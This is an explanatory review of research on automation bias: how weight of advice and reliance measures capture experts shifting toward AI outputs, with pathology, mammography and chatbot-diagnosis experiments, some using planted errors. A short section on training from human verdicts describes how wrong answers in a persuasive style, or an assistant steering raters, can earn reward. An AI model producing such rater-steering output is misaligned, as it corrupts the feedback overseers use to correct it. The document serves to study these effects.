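# Evidence that AI assistance shifts expert judgments toward the assistant's outputs

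## How a shift toward an assistant's output is measured

Many people who judge things for a living now use an AI assistant. A pathologist examines a tissue slide alongside a machine's estimate, and a programmer reviews code alongside a language model's list of alleged bugs. Their final judgments tend to be closer to the assistant's output than they otherwise would be. Researchers in medicine, psychology and computer science have measured this shift as the difference between what an evaluator (the person who judges) concludes with the assistant and what the same person, or a comparable one, concludes without it.

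People who move toward a better-informed adviser usually become more accurate, so a shift toward an assistant's output does not by itself show a problem. The concern is steering, meaning movement that follows the assistant's output whether or not that output is correct. An experimenter can detect steering in two ways. The first is to look at items on which the assistant is wrong, which requires a gold label, an answer that the experimenter treats as correct. Gold labels can be unreliable, for instance where annotators wrote them with an assistant's suggestion in view. The second is to vary the assistant's output at random and see whether judgments vary with it.

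The methods for measuring this shift predate chatbots. Psychologists who study advice have used the "judge-advisor system" since Sniezek and Buckley set it out in 1995, in which a person makes an estimate, receives someone else's, and may then revise their own. Aviation researchers described pilots who accepted what an automated system indicated and overlooked contrary signs, and medical informatics researchers later raised the same concern about software that advises doctors. The measures from psychology are mostly for numerical estimates, while those from medicine are mostly for answers that are either right or wrong.

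### Weight of advice

For numerical judgments the standard measure is the weight of advice, which Harvey and Fischer introduced in 1997:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an evaluator first answers 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 50. The evaluator has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the advice, so the weight on the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the evaluator kept the first answer, and a weight of 1 means that the evaluator adopted the advice fully. The weight is negative when the evaluator moves away from the advice and above 1 when the evaluator moves past it.

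How large should the weight be? Call it *w*. The final error is then (1 − *w*) times the evaluator's own error plus *w* times the adviser's. If both errors average zero and have nothing to do with each other, the variance of the final error is (1 − *w*)² × own error variance + *w*² × adviser's error variance. That sum is smallest at

best weight = own error variance / (own error variance + adviser's error variance)

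An evaluator who is as accurate as the adviser should give the advice a weight of 0.5. If the evaluator's typical error is 10 points and the adviser's is 5, the variances are 100 and 25 and the best weight is 0.8, which reduces the typical error to about 4.5. An evaluator who moves only halfway has a typical error of about 5.6, which is worse than the 5 from copying the adviser outright.

The benchmark depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. If the evaluator's typical error is 5 and the adviser's is 10, the best weight on the adviser's judgment is still 0.2 when their errors are independent. It falls to zero when their errors correlate at 0.5, which could happen if both misread the same misleading features of an image. A weight of 0.5 is therefore right for one particular case, and a measured weight of 0.4 can be too low or too high depending on who the adviser is.

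People usually move too little toward advice from another person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, put the usual shift at 30–35% of the distance from the first estimate to the advice, a fraction called the weight of advice. A shift of 50% would be best for accuracy when the adviser is one randomly chosen individual. Their experiments tested whether people respond differently to advice from an algorithm. In one, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds (he weighed 164) and guessed again. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm, others that it came from earlier participants. The average weight of advice was 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human one. Participants also gave more weight to advice labelled as algorithmic when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction. The 119 researchers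 asked to predict the attraction result expected, on average, that people would favour the human advice.

The algorithm's number was nearly perfect, and participants who gave it more weight became more accurate, so a weight of 0.45 does not necessarily show too much deference. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 people that the human advice came from one person and the algorithm's advice from the estimates of 314. By the formula above, the average of 314 independent, unbiased guesses should get nearly all the weight. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the single person's 0.24. Both weights were below the formula's benchmark, and the algorithm's was much further below.

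Logg's team compared 70 professionals in United States national security with 301 online workers on a weight estimate and three forecasts. The professionals heavily discounted all advice, and when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of the lay participants. Three forecast questions are weak evidence about experts in general, but the result shows that a small shift toward advice is not always better.

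Weight of advice is also undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026, *Stuck on Suggestions*). Researchers often clip values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, which can pull the average toward the middle. Some avoid out-of-range values by using absolute distances. They divide the distance from the first to the final estimate by the sum of that distance and the distance from the final estimate to the advice. This variant doesn't show whether the evaluator moved toward the advice or away from it.

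Clipping and the absolute-distance variant can both show influence where there is none, especially on noisy tasks. For example, an evaluator might ignore advice of 60 but answer inconsistently, so that after a first estimate of 40, the second is 50 half the time and 30 the other half. The raw weights are 0.5 and −0.5, which correctly average to zero. Clipping changes them to 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25. The absolute-distance variant gives 0.5 and 0.25, which average about 0.38.

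Another approach is to regress the final estimate on the first estimate and the advice, and read the two coefficients as weights. This handles extreme cases better, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that the coefficients become hard to interpret when the evaluator and adviser draw on the same information. A related problem arises when evaluators are inconsistent, so that the first estimate is a noisy measure of what they think. An accurate adviser's estimate then partly serves as a proxy for the evaluator's own opinion, and its coefficient is positive even if the evaluator ignored the advice.

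Randomly varying the advice avoids most of these difficulties. If half the evaluators see 40 for a given item and half see 60, and their final answers average 46 and 54, then a 20-point difference in the advice has produced an 8-point difference in the answers, a weight of 0.4. This method needs neither a first estimate nor a gold label. Because 40 and 60 cannot both be right, the shift cannot be entirely due to evaluators recognizing correct advice. The drawback is that the experimenter must show some evaluators a number that no working system produced.

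### Accepting and rejecting

Many evaluators decide whether an answer, a diagnosis or a piece of code is correct, rather than estimating anything. For these decisions, the simplest measures are also the easiest to misread. Suppose an evaluator judges 100 outputs, 50 correct and 50 wrong, either alone or with an assistant that argues in favour of each one.

| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
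| Correct outputs accepted, of 50 | 35 | 45 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 50 | 15 | 25 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 50% |

Accuracy is the same in both columns, because the evaluator gains ten correct verdicts on the good outputs and loses ten on the bad ones. But the acceptance rate rises by 20 percentage points, and so does the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts as correct. A researcher who reported only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the assistant made no difference. Whether the shift matters depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong output does three times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the total harm rises from 60 units to 80.

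The measured change in accuracy also depends on how many of the assistant's outputs are correct. If the evaluator keeps the same habits but 90 of the 100 outputs are correct, accuracy is 86% with the assistant and 70% without. If only 10 are correct, it is 54% with the assistant and 70% without. The same assistant therefore appears to help or hinder greatly depending on how many wrong outputs the experimenter included. The false positive rate does not change with the mix in this way, so there is good reason to report it separately.

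Over-reliance means doing worse with the assistant than without it on items where the assistant is wrong. In the table, the assistant is wrong about the 50 bad outputs, and the evaluator's correct verdicts on them fall from 35 without it to 25 with it. Under-reliance means failing to adopt the assistant's output where it is right, as the assisted evaluator does with 5 of the 50 good outputs. Both terms describe behavior. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that over-reliance is something people do, while trust is a state of mind, and that people may rely on a system to save time as well as because they trust it. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a count of verdicts.

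Researchers define "over-reliance" differently. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define it as accepting incorrect advice. That is simple to count, but it includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines it more narrowly, as switching from a correct first answer to incorrect advice. This is one of four outcomes in a scheme that covers every case in which exactly one of the two parties starts out correct. An evaluator who starts out right either keeps that answer or switches to the wrong advice, and an evaluator who starts out wrong either switches to the correct advice or keeps the mistake.

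*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two ratios based on this scheme. Relative AI reliance is the number of times the evaluator switched to correct advice, divided by all cases in which such a switch was possible. Relative self-reliance is the number of times the evaluator kept a correct first answer against wrong advice, divided by all cases in which the first answer was correct and the advice was wrong. The paper also includes the switch fraction, which is the share of all disagreements in which the evaluator adopts the system's answer. The two ratios capture differences in judgment that the switch fraction misses. In a set of 40 disagreements, for example, the system might be right in 20 and the evaluator in the other 20. If one evaluator switches in 10 of each, and another switches only in the 20 cases where the system is right, both have a switch fraction of 0.5. But the first does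 no better than chance at deciding when to switch, while the second decides correctly every time. Both ratios are 0.5 for the first evaluator and 1 for the second.

The scheme does not count cases in which the evaluator's first answer and the advice are wrong in the same way, because the evaluator does not switch. Yet the agreement may well have stopped the evaluator from looking again. "Accept" and "reject" are also too coarse for long text, since a language model's output can be partly correct, as Ibrahim and colleagues note.

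Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance directly, rather than only agreement or switching, and kept 22 of 729 search results. Novices took part in 20 of those 22. Because these direct measures come largely from experiments on people with no special training in the task, their typical values may not apply to doctors or engineers.

### Human verdicts as a training signal

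The false positive rate matters especially for language models because developers train them on human verdicts, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual version, people see two outputs for the same request and mark the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, which scores outputs so that the difference between two scores predicts which output people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The procedure uses no gold labels unless the raters have them, so the reward reflects what raters approve of, which matches what is correct only as far as they can tell the difference. If a style of explanation raises the share of wrong answers that raters accept from 30% to 50%, wrong answers in that style earn reward more often, and training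 will tend to produce more of them. Similarly, if an assistant steers the raters' verdicts, the reward will reflect that influence.

### Two senses of "directional"

Reports of these experiments often describe a shift as "directional", which can mean two things. Evaluators may follow the assistant's output, accepting more when it favours acceptance and rejecting more when it favours rejection. Or they may shift the same way regardless of the item. For example, an assistant that only lists flaws may push evaluators toward "flawed" on good and bad work alike, and one that only writes supporting arguments may push them toward "approve".

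The fixed push and the following can be calculated separately if the assistant favours some items and disfavours others. Suppose it favours half the items and disfavours the other half, and evaluators working alone accept 50% of each group. With the assistant, they accept 75% of the favoured items and 35% of the disfavoured ones, changes of +25 and −15 percentage points. The average of the two changes, +5, is the fixed push. Half the difference between them, 20, is how much evaluators follow the assistant. An experimenter who looked only at the overall acceptance rate would see a rise from 50% to 55% and miss the larger effect. If the changes were +20 and −20, the overall rate would stay at 50% even though evaluators followed the assistant just as much.

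If the assistant's output always points the same way, as in the table above, no analysis of the verdicts can distinguish following from a fixed push. A fixed push is easier to correct, because one can raise or lower the bar for acceptance by a known amount. With following, evaluators adopt the assistant's mistakes, and changing the bar does not reveal which verdicts are affected.

Psychologists use two terms for following an assistant's output, automation bias and anchoring. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output while discounting contrary information. It leads to errors of commission, where someone acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to move toward a value seen beforehand. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it in 1974 with anchors that had no bearing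 on the question, so it does not require any belief in the source. Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring on a machine's number as one facet of automation bias, and a single shifted estimate does not show whether anchoring alone caused it. Changing the label while keeping the number fixed helps to separate the two. In the weight-guessing experiment of Logg and colleagues, the shift toward the same figure rose from 0.30 under a human label to 0.45 under the label "algorithm". The label caused that increase, but the initial 0.30 had some other cause, whether anchoring or a sensible respect for other people's guesses.

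### Three experimental designs

What an experimenter can learn about a shift depends on the comparison, and most experiments use one of three.

In a before-and-after design, the evaluator answers alone, sees the assistant's output and answers again. Of the three designs, only this one records each person's starting point, which the weight of advice and the four-outcome scheme both require. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this kind of sequence and four showed the output from the start (some did both). People change their minds on a second look even without advice, so a strict version needs a control group that answers twice and sees nothing in between. Answering first can also anchor evaluators to their own answer, whereas in many workplaces the machine's output is on the screen before anyone has formed a view. Before-and-after experiments may therefore understate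 the output's influence in daily use. Some researchers leave weeks between the two answers so that people forget the first, but this replaces the anchoring problem with the problem of unsteady judgments described earlier.

An experimenter can instead compare assisted with unassisted work, using separate groups of people or separate sets of items. This comes closest to measuring what a hospital or a company would want to know, which is whether the work gets better. However, the overall result combines gains and losses. If the assistant is right on 80% of items and raises accuracy on those by 15 points, but is wrong on the other 20% and lowers accuracy on those by 30 points, the experimenter sees only a net gain of 6 points. Splitting the items by whether the assistant was right shows the two effects separately. Assisted and unassisted work must then be compared on the same items, because items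 the assistant gets wrong are often hard for people too, and a low score on them may not be caused by the assistant. Even after the split, the experimenter sees group averages and cannot tell which individuals would have answered differently without the assistant.

The most direct test of steering compares wrong advice with correct advice. The experimenter plants errors, ideally at random and on the same items, so that only the content of the advice can explain a difference in verdicts. The narrative review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment of this type by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the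 suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Those gaps are very large, and they were smaller but still present among more experienced readers. But each gap combines how much correct suggestions helped with how much wrong ones hurt, and only unaided readings of the same images could separate the two. The experimenters also chose the error rate, the kind of error and the run of ten correct suggestions that came first. Planted errors may be cruder than a real system's, which makes them easier for readers to catch, or they may occur where a real system would seldom fail. Researchers can answer more questions with three groups, who see correct advice, wrong advice or no advice, than with any two-way comparison.

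The first attempts to estimate the general size of this shift came from medicine, before language models. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed experiments on clinical decision support, software that offers doctors and nurses diagnoses or warnings. They observed that most research found better performance overall and often overlooked the new errors the software introduced. Goddard's thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), describes the review more fully and pools four experiments that compared erroneous output with a control condition. Clinicians who received erroneous output made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for the controls. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

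The control figure matters as much as the ratio. Clinicians made the error four times in ten without any prompting, so counting all errors after bad advice as the software's effect would have included many that would have happened anyway. The pool is also small, with only four experiments, and they differ somewhat. Three concerned computer readings of electrocardiograms. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in drug orders that were either computer-generated or handwritten, and such orders are hardly advice.

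Goddard considered "negative consultations" the clearest measure of automation bias. These are cases in which a clinician had the right answer, consulted the system and changed to a wrong one. They made up 6% to 11% of decisions in four before-and-after experiments. Where she also reported improvements, they were larger. In one experiment, 12% of cases changed for the better and 6% for the worse. In another, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, while 7% of cases went from right to wrong. None of the four controlled for answers that clinicians would have changed on reflection, without the system. At least one tested reference sources that clinicians chose and searched themselves, unlike an assistant that gives an answer unasked.

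Dividing by all decisions also makes the rate hard to interpret. If the system was wrong in a tenth of cases, a rate of 7% means that clinicians gave up a correct answer in up to 70% of the cases where it could have misled them. If the system was wrong half the time, that upper limit is 14%. Goddard found that authors rarely stated how reliable their system was, so readers cannot make the conversion. When Rosbach and colleagues gave pathologists a machine's estimate of tumour content, they kept the count of negative consultations and divided it by all assisted judgments.

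## Pathologists given a machine estimate of tumour content

Laboratories often sequence the DNA of a tumour to help choose a treatment, and the test is only reliable if enough of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. Counting every cell takes too long, so pathologists estimate the share by eye. They find this hard, and experts often disagree about the same slide. Tumour cells can be much larger than the inflammatory cells around them, so the area a tumour covers is a poor guide to its share of the cells. If a pathologist's estimate is too high, the laboratory may trust a test that has missed a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

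Rosbach and colleagues used this task to measure how far an AI estimate shifts the judgments of people who do such work professionally. Of the 31 people who began, 28 finished: 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one non-physician member of staff. More than half had over 15 years of experience. The researchers recruited them from their own professional network and checked their credentials. The participants were not paid, according to an earlier report of the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024).

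Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of breast and bowel tissue. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images again with an AI estimate, the cells the AI had detected, and example images meant to explain its reasoning. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The gold label was the percentage calculated from cell-by-cell annotations in public datasets.

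The AI's estimates came from a working cell detector that the researchers had trained on only one of the three datasets that supplied the images. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, so participants faced the kind of mistake that a real system makes on unfamiliar material. Their average error still fell from about 14.4 percentage points without the AI to about 12.0 with it, a statistically significant improvement.

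### How much weight the AI's estimate carried

To find out how much the AI contributed to the final estimates, Rosbach's team fitted a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that also allows for each person's general tendency to estimate high or low. Across all 560 assisted judgments the result was:

final estimate = constant + 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate + personal adjustment

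If a pathologist gave two images the same first estimate, but the AI's estimate was 10 points higher for one of them, the statistical model would predict a final estimate 4.4 points higher for that image. The AI's estimate therefore counted for nearly as much as the pathologist's own. Rosbach and colleagues call this a moderate anchoring effect. They note that it exceeds the usual shift of about 30% of the way toward advice, and they cite 50% as the rational amount.

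The rational benchmark of 50% is the best weight only if the AI is as accurate as the pathologist. The average weight of 0.44 is slightly below that, but it would be the best weight if the errors were independent and the AI's typical error were about 13% larger than the pathologist's. The AI was closer to the gold label than the pathologist's first estimate in 297 judgments and further away in 234. This suggests that their accuracy was similar, although the count ignores how large the errors were. The average weight therefore gives little reason to think that the pathologists deferred too much.

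Pathologists' reliance on the AI can be about right on average but wrong for individual images. Ideally, they would have relied heavily on the AI for images that it read well and hardly at all for the others. The researchers fitted the model separately to judgments where the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the pathologist's and to those where it was further away. The AI's coefficient was 0.74 in the first group and 0.30 in the second. They take the 0.30 as a sign that participants could not fully disregard poor advice.

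Giving some weight to the less accurate estimate can still help, however. Suppose the true figure is 50%, the pathologist first answers 40% and the AI's estimate is 70%. The AI is further off, but a pathologist who moves a third of the way toward its estimate reaches the right answer. If the pathologist had first answered 60%, any movement toward 70% would have made the answer worse. Giving weight to the poorer estimate is sure to do harm only when both estimates are too high or both are too low.

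All of these coefficients have a more serious problem, which is the inconsistency of evaluators described earlier. The two rounds were two weeks apart, and people who estimate by eye don't give the same answer twice. Suppose a pathologist ignores the AI completely and makes errors that are as large as the AI's but vary at random from one round to the next. A regression would still give the first estimate and the AI's estimate coefficients of nearly 0.5 each, which is close to what Rosbach's team found.

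Real pathologists are unlikely to be that erratic, since some of their errors will recur whenever they see the same image. If half of their error variance recurs and half is random, pathologists who ignored the AI would still produce a coefficient of about 0.25. A measured 0.44 would then mean that they gave the AI a true weight of about 0.25. The AI almost certainly had some influence, because inconsistency alone would not have made the second round more accurate. But 0.44 probably overestimates that influence, and a second unaided round would have shown by how much.

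The researchers also calculated the absolute-distance variant of the weight of advice, which averaged 0.51. They take its agreement with the regression as evidence that the variant is valid, but inconsistent answers inflate both estimates, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Correct verdicts overturned by wrong advice

Laboratories often need to know whether tumour content is above the minimum for a particular test more than they need the exact percentage. Rosbach and colleagues used a minimum of 25%, the requirement for direct DNA sequencing, and counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of that threshold as the gold label. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgments (about 7%), the AI was wrong and the pathologist changed from a correct answer given without assistance to a wrong one. In another 29, the AI was correct and the pathologist changed from a wrong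 answer to a correct one.

Among the verdicts that changed to match the AI's, 38 got worse and 29 got better, even though the average error shrank. Both can happen because a large improvement in an estimate may not change the verdict, while a small slip can. If the truth is 40%, moving from 60% to 45% greatly reduces the error but leaves the verdict the same, while moving from 26% to 24% reverses the verdict but barely affects the average error. With so few changed verdicts, the split could also easily be chance. Most of the harmful changes were probably more than small slips, though, because the final estimates in those 38 cases missed the truth by an average of 23.6 points.

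The 7% falls within the 6% to 11% that Goddard found in other areas of medicine, and Rosbach's team take this as a sign that automation bias is robust across clinical settings. However, the 7% has the same weaknesses as Goddard's rates. It depends on how often the AI was wrong, and some of the 38 reversals would have happened without the AI, particularly on images near the 25% line.

The researchers also infer from the total of 67 that pathologists were reluctant to adopt estimates that contradicted their own. But in many of the 560 judgments, the AI and the pathologist will have been on the same side of the cutoff, so the pathologist had no reason to give way. The rate of giving way should be calculated only from the cases where they disagreed.

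### Time pressure, experience and confidence

Without the AI, the ten-second countdown raised the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. With the AI, the error rose from 11.7 to 12.2 points. The AI may therefore have reduced the effect of time pressure, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

Pathologists under time pressure also gave the AI's estimate more weight. Its coefficient rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the coefficient of their own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure strengthens anchoring, because people under strain rely on the system to save effort.

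The pathologists' greater weight on the AI under time pressure could reflect good judgment. Time pressure increased the typical error in their own estimates by about 13% and did not affect the AI's estimates, so they had reason to rely on the AI more. If the best weight on the AI was 0.5 without the countdown, the formula for the best weight gives about 0.56 with it, and this increase of 0.06 is close to the observed 0.07. Hurried first estimates are probably also less consistent, which would raise the AI's coefficient even if the pathologists did not defer to it more.

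Wrong advice overturned a correct verdict 19 times with time pressure and 19 times without it. Rosbach's team argue that time pressure made the resulting errors worse, since the average error was 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. In their earlier report, they also found that reliance on the AI in these cases, measured by absolute distance, was 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it. Both comparisons use 19 cases per condition, and the cases varied so widely that differences of this size could well be chance. A countdown on each image also differs from the usual pressure in a pathology department, which comes from the number of samples waiting.

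More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The researchers sorted them into four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up, or 0.18 from the lowest band to the highest. Only two people were in the lowest band, so the estimate depends mainly on differences among people with at least five years of experience. Experienced pathologists may also be more consistent, which would lower their reliance scores on this measure even if they treated the AI the same way as everyone else.

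Participants rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. Each extra point of confidence in the unaided estimate was associated with 0.03 less reliance on the AI, which was only borderline significant, while each extra point in the assisted estimate was associated with 0.08 more. Participants gave the second rating when they submitted their final answer, so those whose answers ended up near the AI's may have felt confident because the two agreed. The second result therefore doesn't establish that confidence made people defer.

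### Mammograms with planted errors

The AI in the pathology experiment made its own mistakes, possibly on images that were also hard for people. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) planted errors in the suggestions. The suggestions used BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next.

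The radiologists fell into three groups by experience. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, gives the group sizes and the average experience of the most experienced group, which was more than 15 years.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Bias score when it was too high |
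|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 4.0 |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 2.4 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.2 |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced. The middle group was only 5 points better than the least experienced group on the wrong suggestions, so a few years of practice gave little protection. The figure for the most experienced group comes from only five people.

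This experiment did not compare aided and unaided readings of the same images. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) did so in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI had missed a cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14.

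For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. This is much stronger evidence of harm than a low score on wrong suggestions alone, because the same readers had caught many of these cancers without help. The AI marks suspicious areas, and readers apparently took a missing mark as reassurance. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases, 0.44 compared with 0.47.

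When the AI wrongly marked suspicious areas in these healthy women, readers recalled fewer of them for further tests, the opposite of following the AI. They correctly cleared a median of 39% of the women, compared with 21% when working alone. The recall rate therefore fell by 18 points when the AI wrongly marked something, and it fell by 32 points when the AI wrongly marked nothing. By the method described earlier, this gives a fixed push of 25 points away from recall and only 7 points of following. These estimates are rough because they use medians from ten readers and compare cancers with healthy breasts.

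The scores shown with the marks offer another explanation. The AI scored each area from 0 to 100 and marked those that scored 10 or higher. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a healthy case with marks scored at 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers flagged something in this case when working alone, but only two did with the AI. The readers may have taken a score of 35 to mean that cancer was unlikely, in which case they were following the AI after all.

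Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, tested whether it helps radiologists to form a view before seeing the AI's. Six breast radiologists in Milan read 200 mammograms. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's categories by one step, small enough to be plausible. When radiologists saw the AI's category before deciding, they followed the wrong one in 36.1% of altered cases. When they saw it after deciding, they gave up a correct first reading for the wrong category in 33.9% of altered cases, so deciding first did little to protect them.

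More experienced radiologists were again somewhat less likely to follow wrong advice. When the AI's category was shown first, the least experienced pair followed wrong advice in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced pair in 30.0%. Both rates fell by about half when the radiologists also saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI. But they did the heatmap readings last, after seeing the same mammograms twice, so familiarity may account for part of the improvement. Each experience group had two radiologists, so the differences between groups are only suggestive.

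Looking less at unmarked tissue does not always make radiologists less accurate. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), another eye-tracking experiment, found that radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately. Whether the narrower search helps depends on how often the AI fails to mark a cancer, and Taib's team had deliberately included many such failures in their test set.

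### Is automation bias a problem of crowd workers?

Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from online workers whom researchers hire for a few minutes at a time. These workers earn more by finishing quickly and lose nothing if they are wrong, so they may accept an AI's answer to save effort. If that is the main cause of the bias, the results are weak evidence about hospitals.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, make a case of this kind. They asked why some studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations had found automation bias (nine, by their count) and others had not (four). Five of the studies that found it hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and set them problems such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two recruited people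 with relevant training but gave them tasks unlike their own work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Three tested experts on realistic tasks and found "much weaker evidence". All four studies that found no automation bias also tested experts on realistic tasks.

The pattern is suggestive, but the survey is weak evidence for it. Its breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten, and it compares them without effect sizes, so "much weaker" is not quantified. Experts are hard to recruit, and a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. According to the survey, most of the studies that found automation bias had used forecasting tasks, which are harder and encourage anyone to rely on the AI. The effects of the crowd workers' lack of motivation and the difficulty of their tasks are therefore hard to separate.

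The experiments on pathologists and radiologists rule out the strongest version of the objection. Dratsch and colleagues found that radiologists doing a familiar task were very inaccurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and Taib and colleagues found that professional screeners using AI missed cancers they had caught without it. The pathology experiment is weaker evidence, because inconsistent estimates could account for part of the shift. But its participants were unpaid volunteers, so they had no financial reason to rush through the images.

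Expertise may still reduce the problem without removing it. In all three experiments that compared levels of experience, the more experienced people followed the AI less. But none of these experiments included crowd workers, and the difference between junior and senior radiologists may not resemble the difference between radiologists and people with no training.

The part of the objection about stakes is harder to answer, because no patient's care depended on these readings and Rosbach's team acknowledge that their participants may have been less careful than at work. A Swedish breast screening trial provides evidence from real decisions. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes an analysis of 54,991 women in the trial. Radiologists and an AI each assessed the women's mammograms, and if any of them flagged one, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to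 recall the woman for further tests.

The radiologists recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by only one radiologist and 4.6% of those flagged only by the AI. Of the women recalled, 3.4% in the first group and 22% in the second had cancer. Multiplying the recall and cancer rates gives about 5 detected cancers per 1,000 mammograms flagged by one radiologist alone and about 10 per 1,000 flagged by the AI alone. The radiologists therefore acted on the AI's flags about a third as often, although those flags led to about twice as many detected cancers per flagged mammogram.

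This looks like under-reliance, the opposite of what the experiments with planted errors found. The investigators suggest that radiologists underestimate the AI. They also note that it may flag cancers whose signs are less obvious to a person, in which case radiologists could decide not to recall a woman without distrusting the AI. They planned to follow up the women in the trial to find out how many cancers were missed in the discussions.

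## Physicians given chatbot diagnoses with planted errors

A large language model such as ChatGPT can give a physician a list of likely diagnoses, with the evidence for and against each and suggested further tests. The systems in the imaging experiments produced numbers, categories and marks on a picture, whereas a chatbot produces an argument in fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that this fluency makes automation bias more likely, because the wording can convey more confidence than the answer deserves, but the review found no experiment that tested this directly.

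In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians catch a chatbot's mistakes. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients described in short written vignettes. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate the models' output critically. The researchers offered every physician recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), which they could use or ignore. A randomly chosen half received the unmodified recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six patients.

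The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. An earlier registration from the same university, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), contains the scoring rubric. Physicians listed three possible diagnoses with findings for and against each, then named their top diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know the physicians' group assignments gave points for each part.

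| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis score | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model that accounts for other differences between the groups. When an adjusted difference is larger than the raw one, the group with planted errors usually had some advantage that partly hid the effect. For example, its physicians might have been slightly stronger or might have finished more of the easier vignettes. With only 22 physicians in each group, chance could easily produce such an imbalance. The raw differences also fall well within the confidence intervals, so it matters little which figure is used.

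### The size of the effect on the flawed vignettes

Both figures average over all six vignettes, so they understate the difference between the groups on the three with planted errors. If the groups did equally well on the three vignettes where both received correct advice, the raw difference of 11.6 points came entirely from the other three, where it was about 23 points. Under the same assumption, the raw difference in the top diagnosis score was about 29 points on the flawed vignettes.

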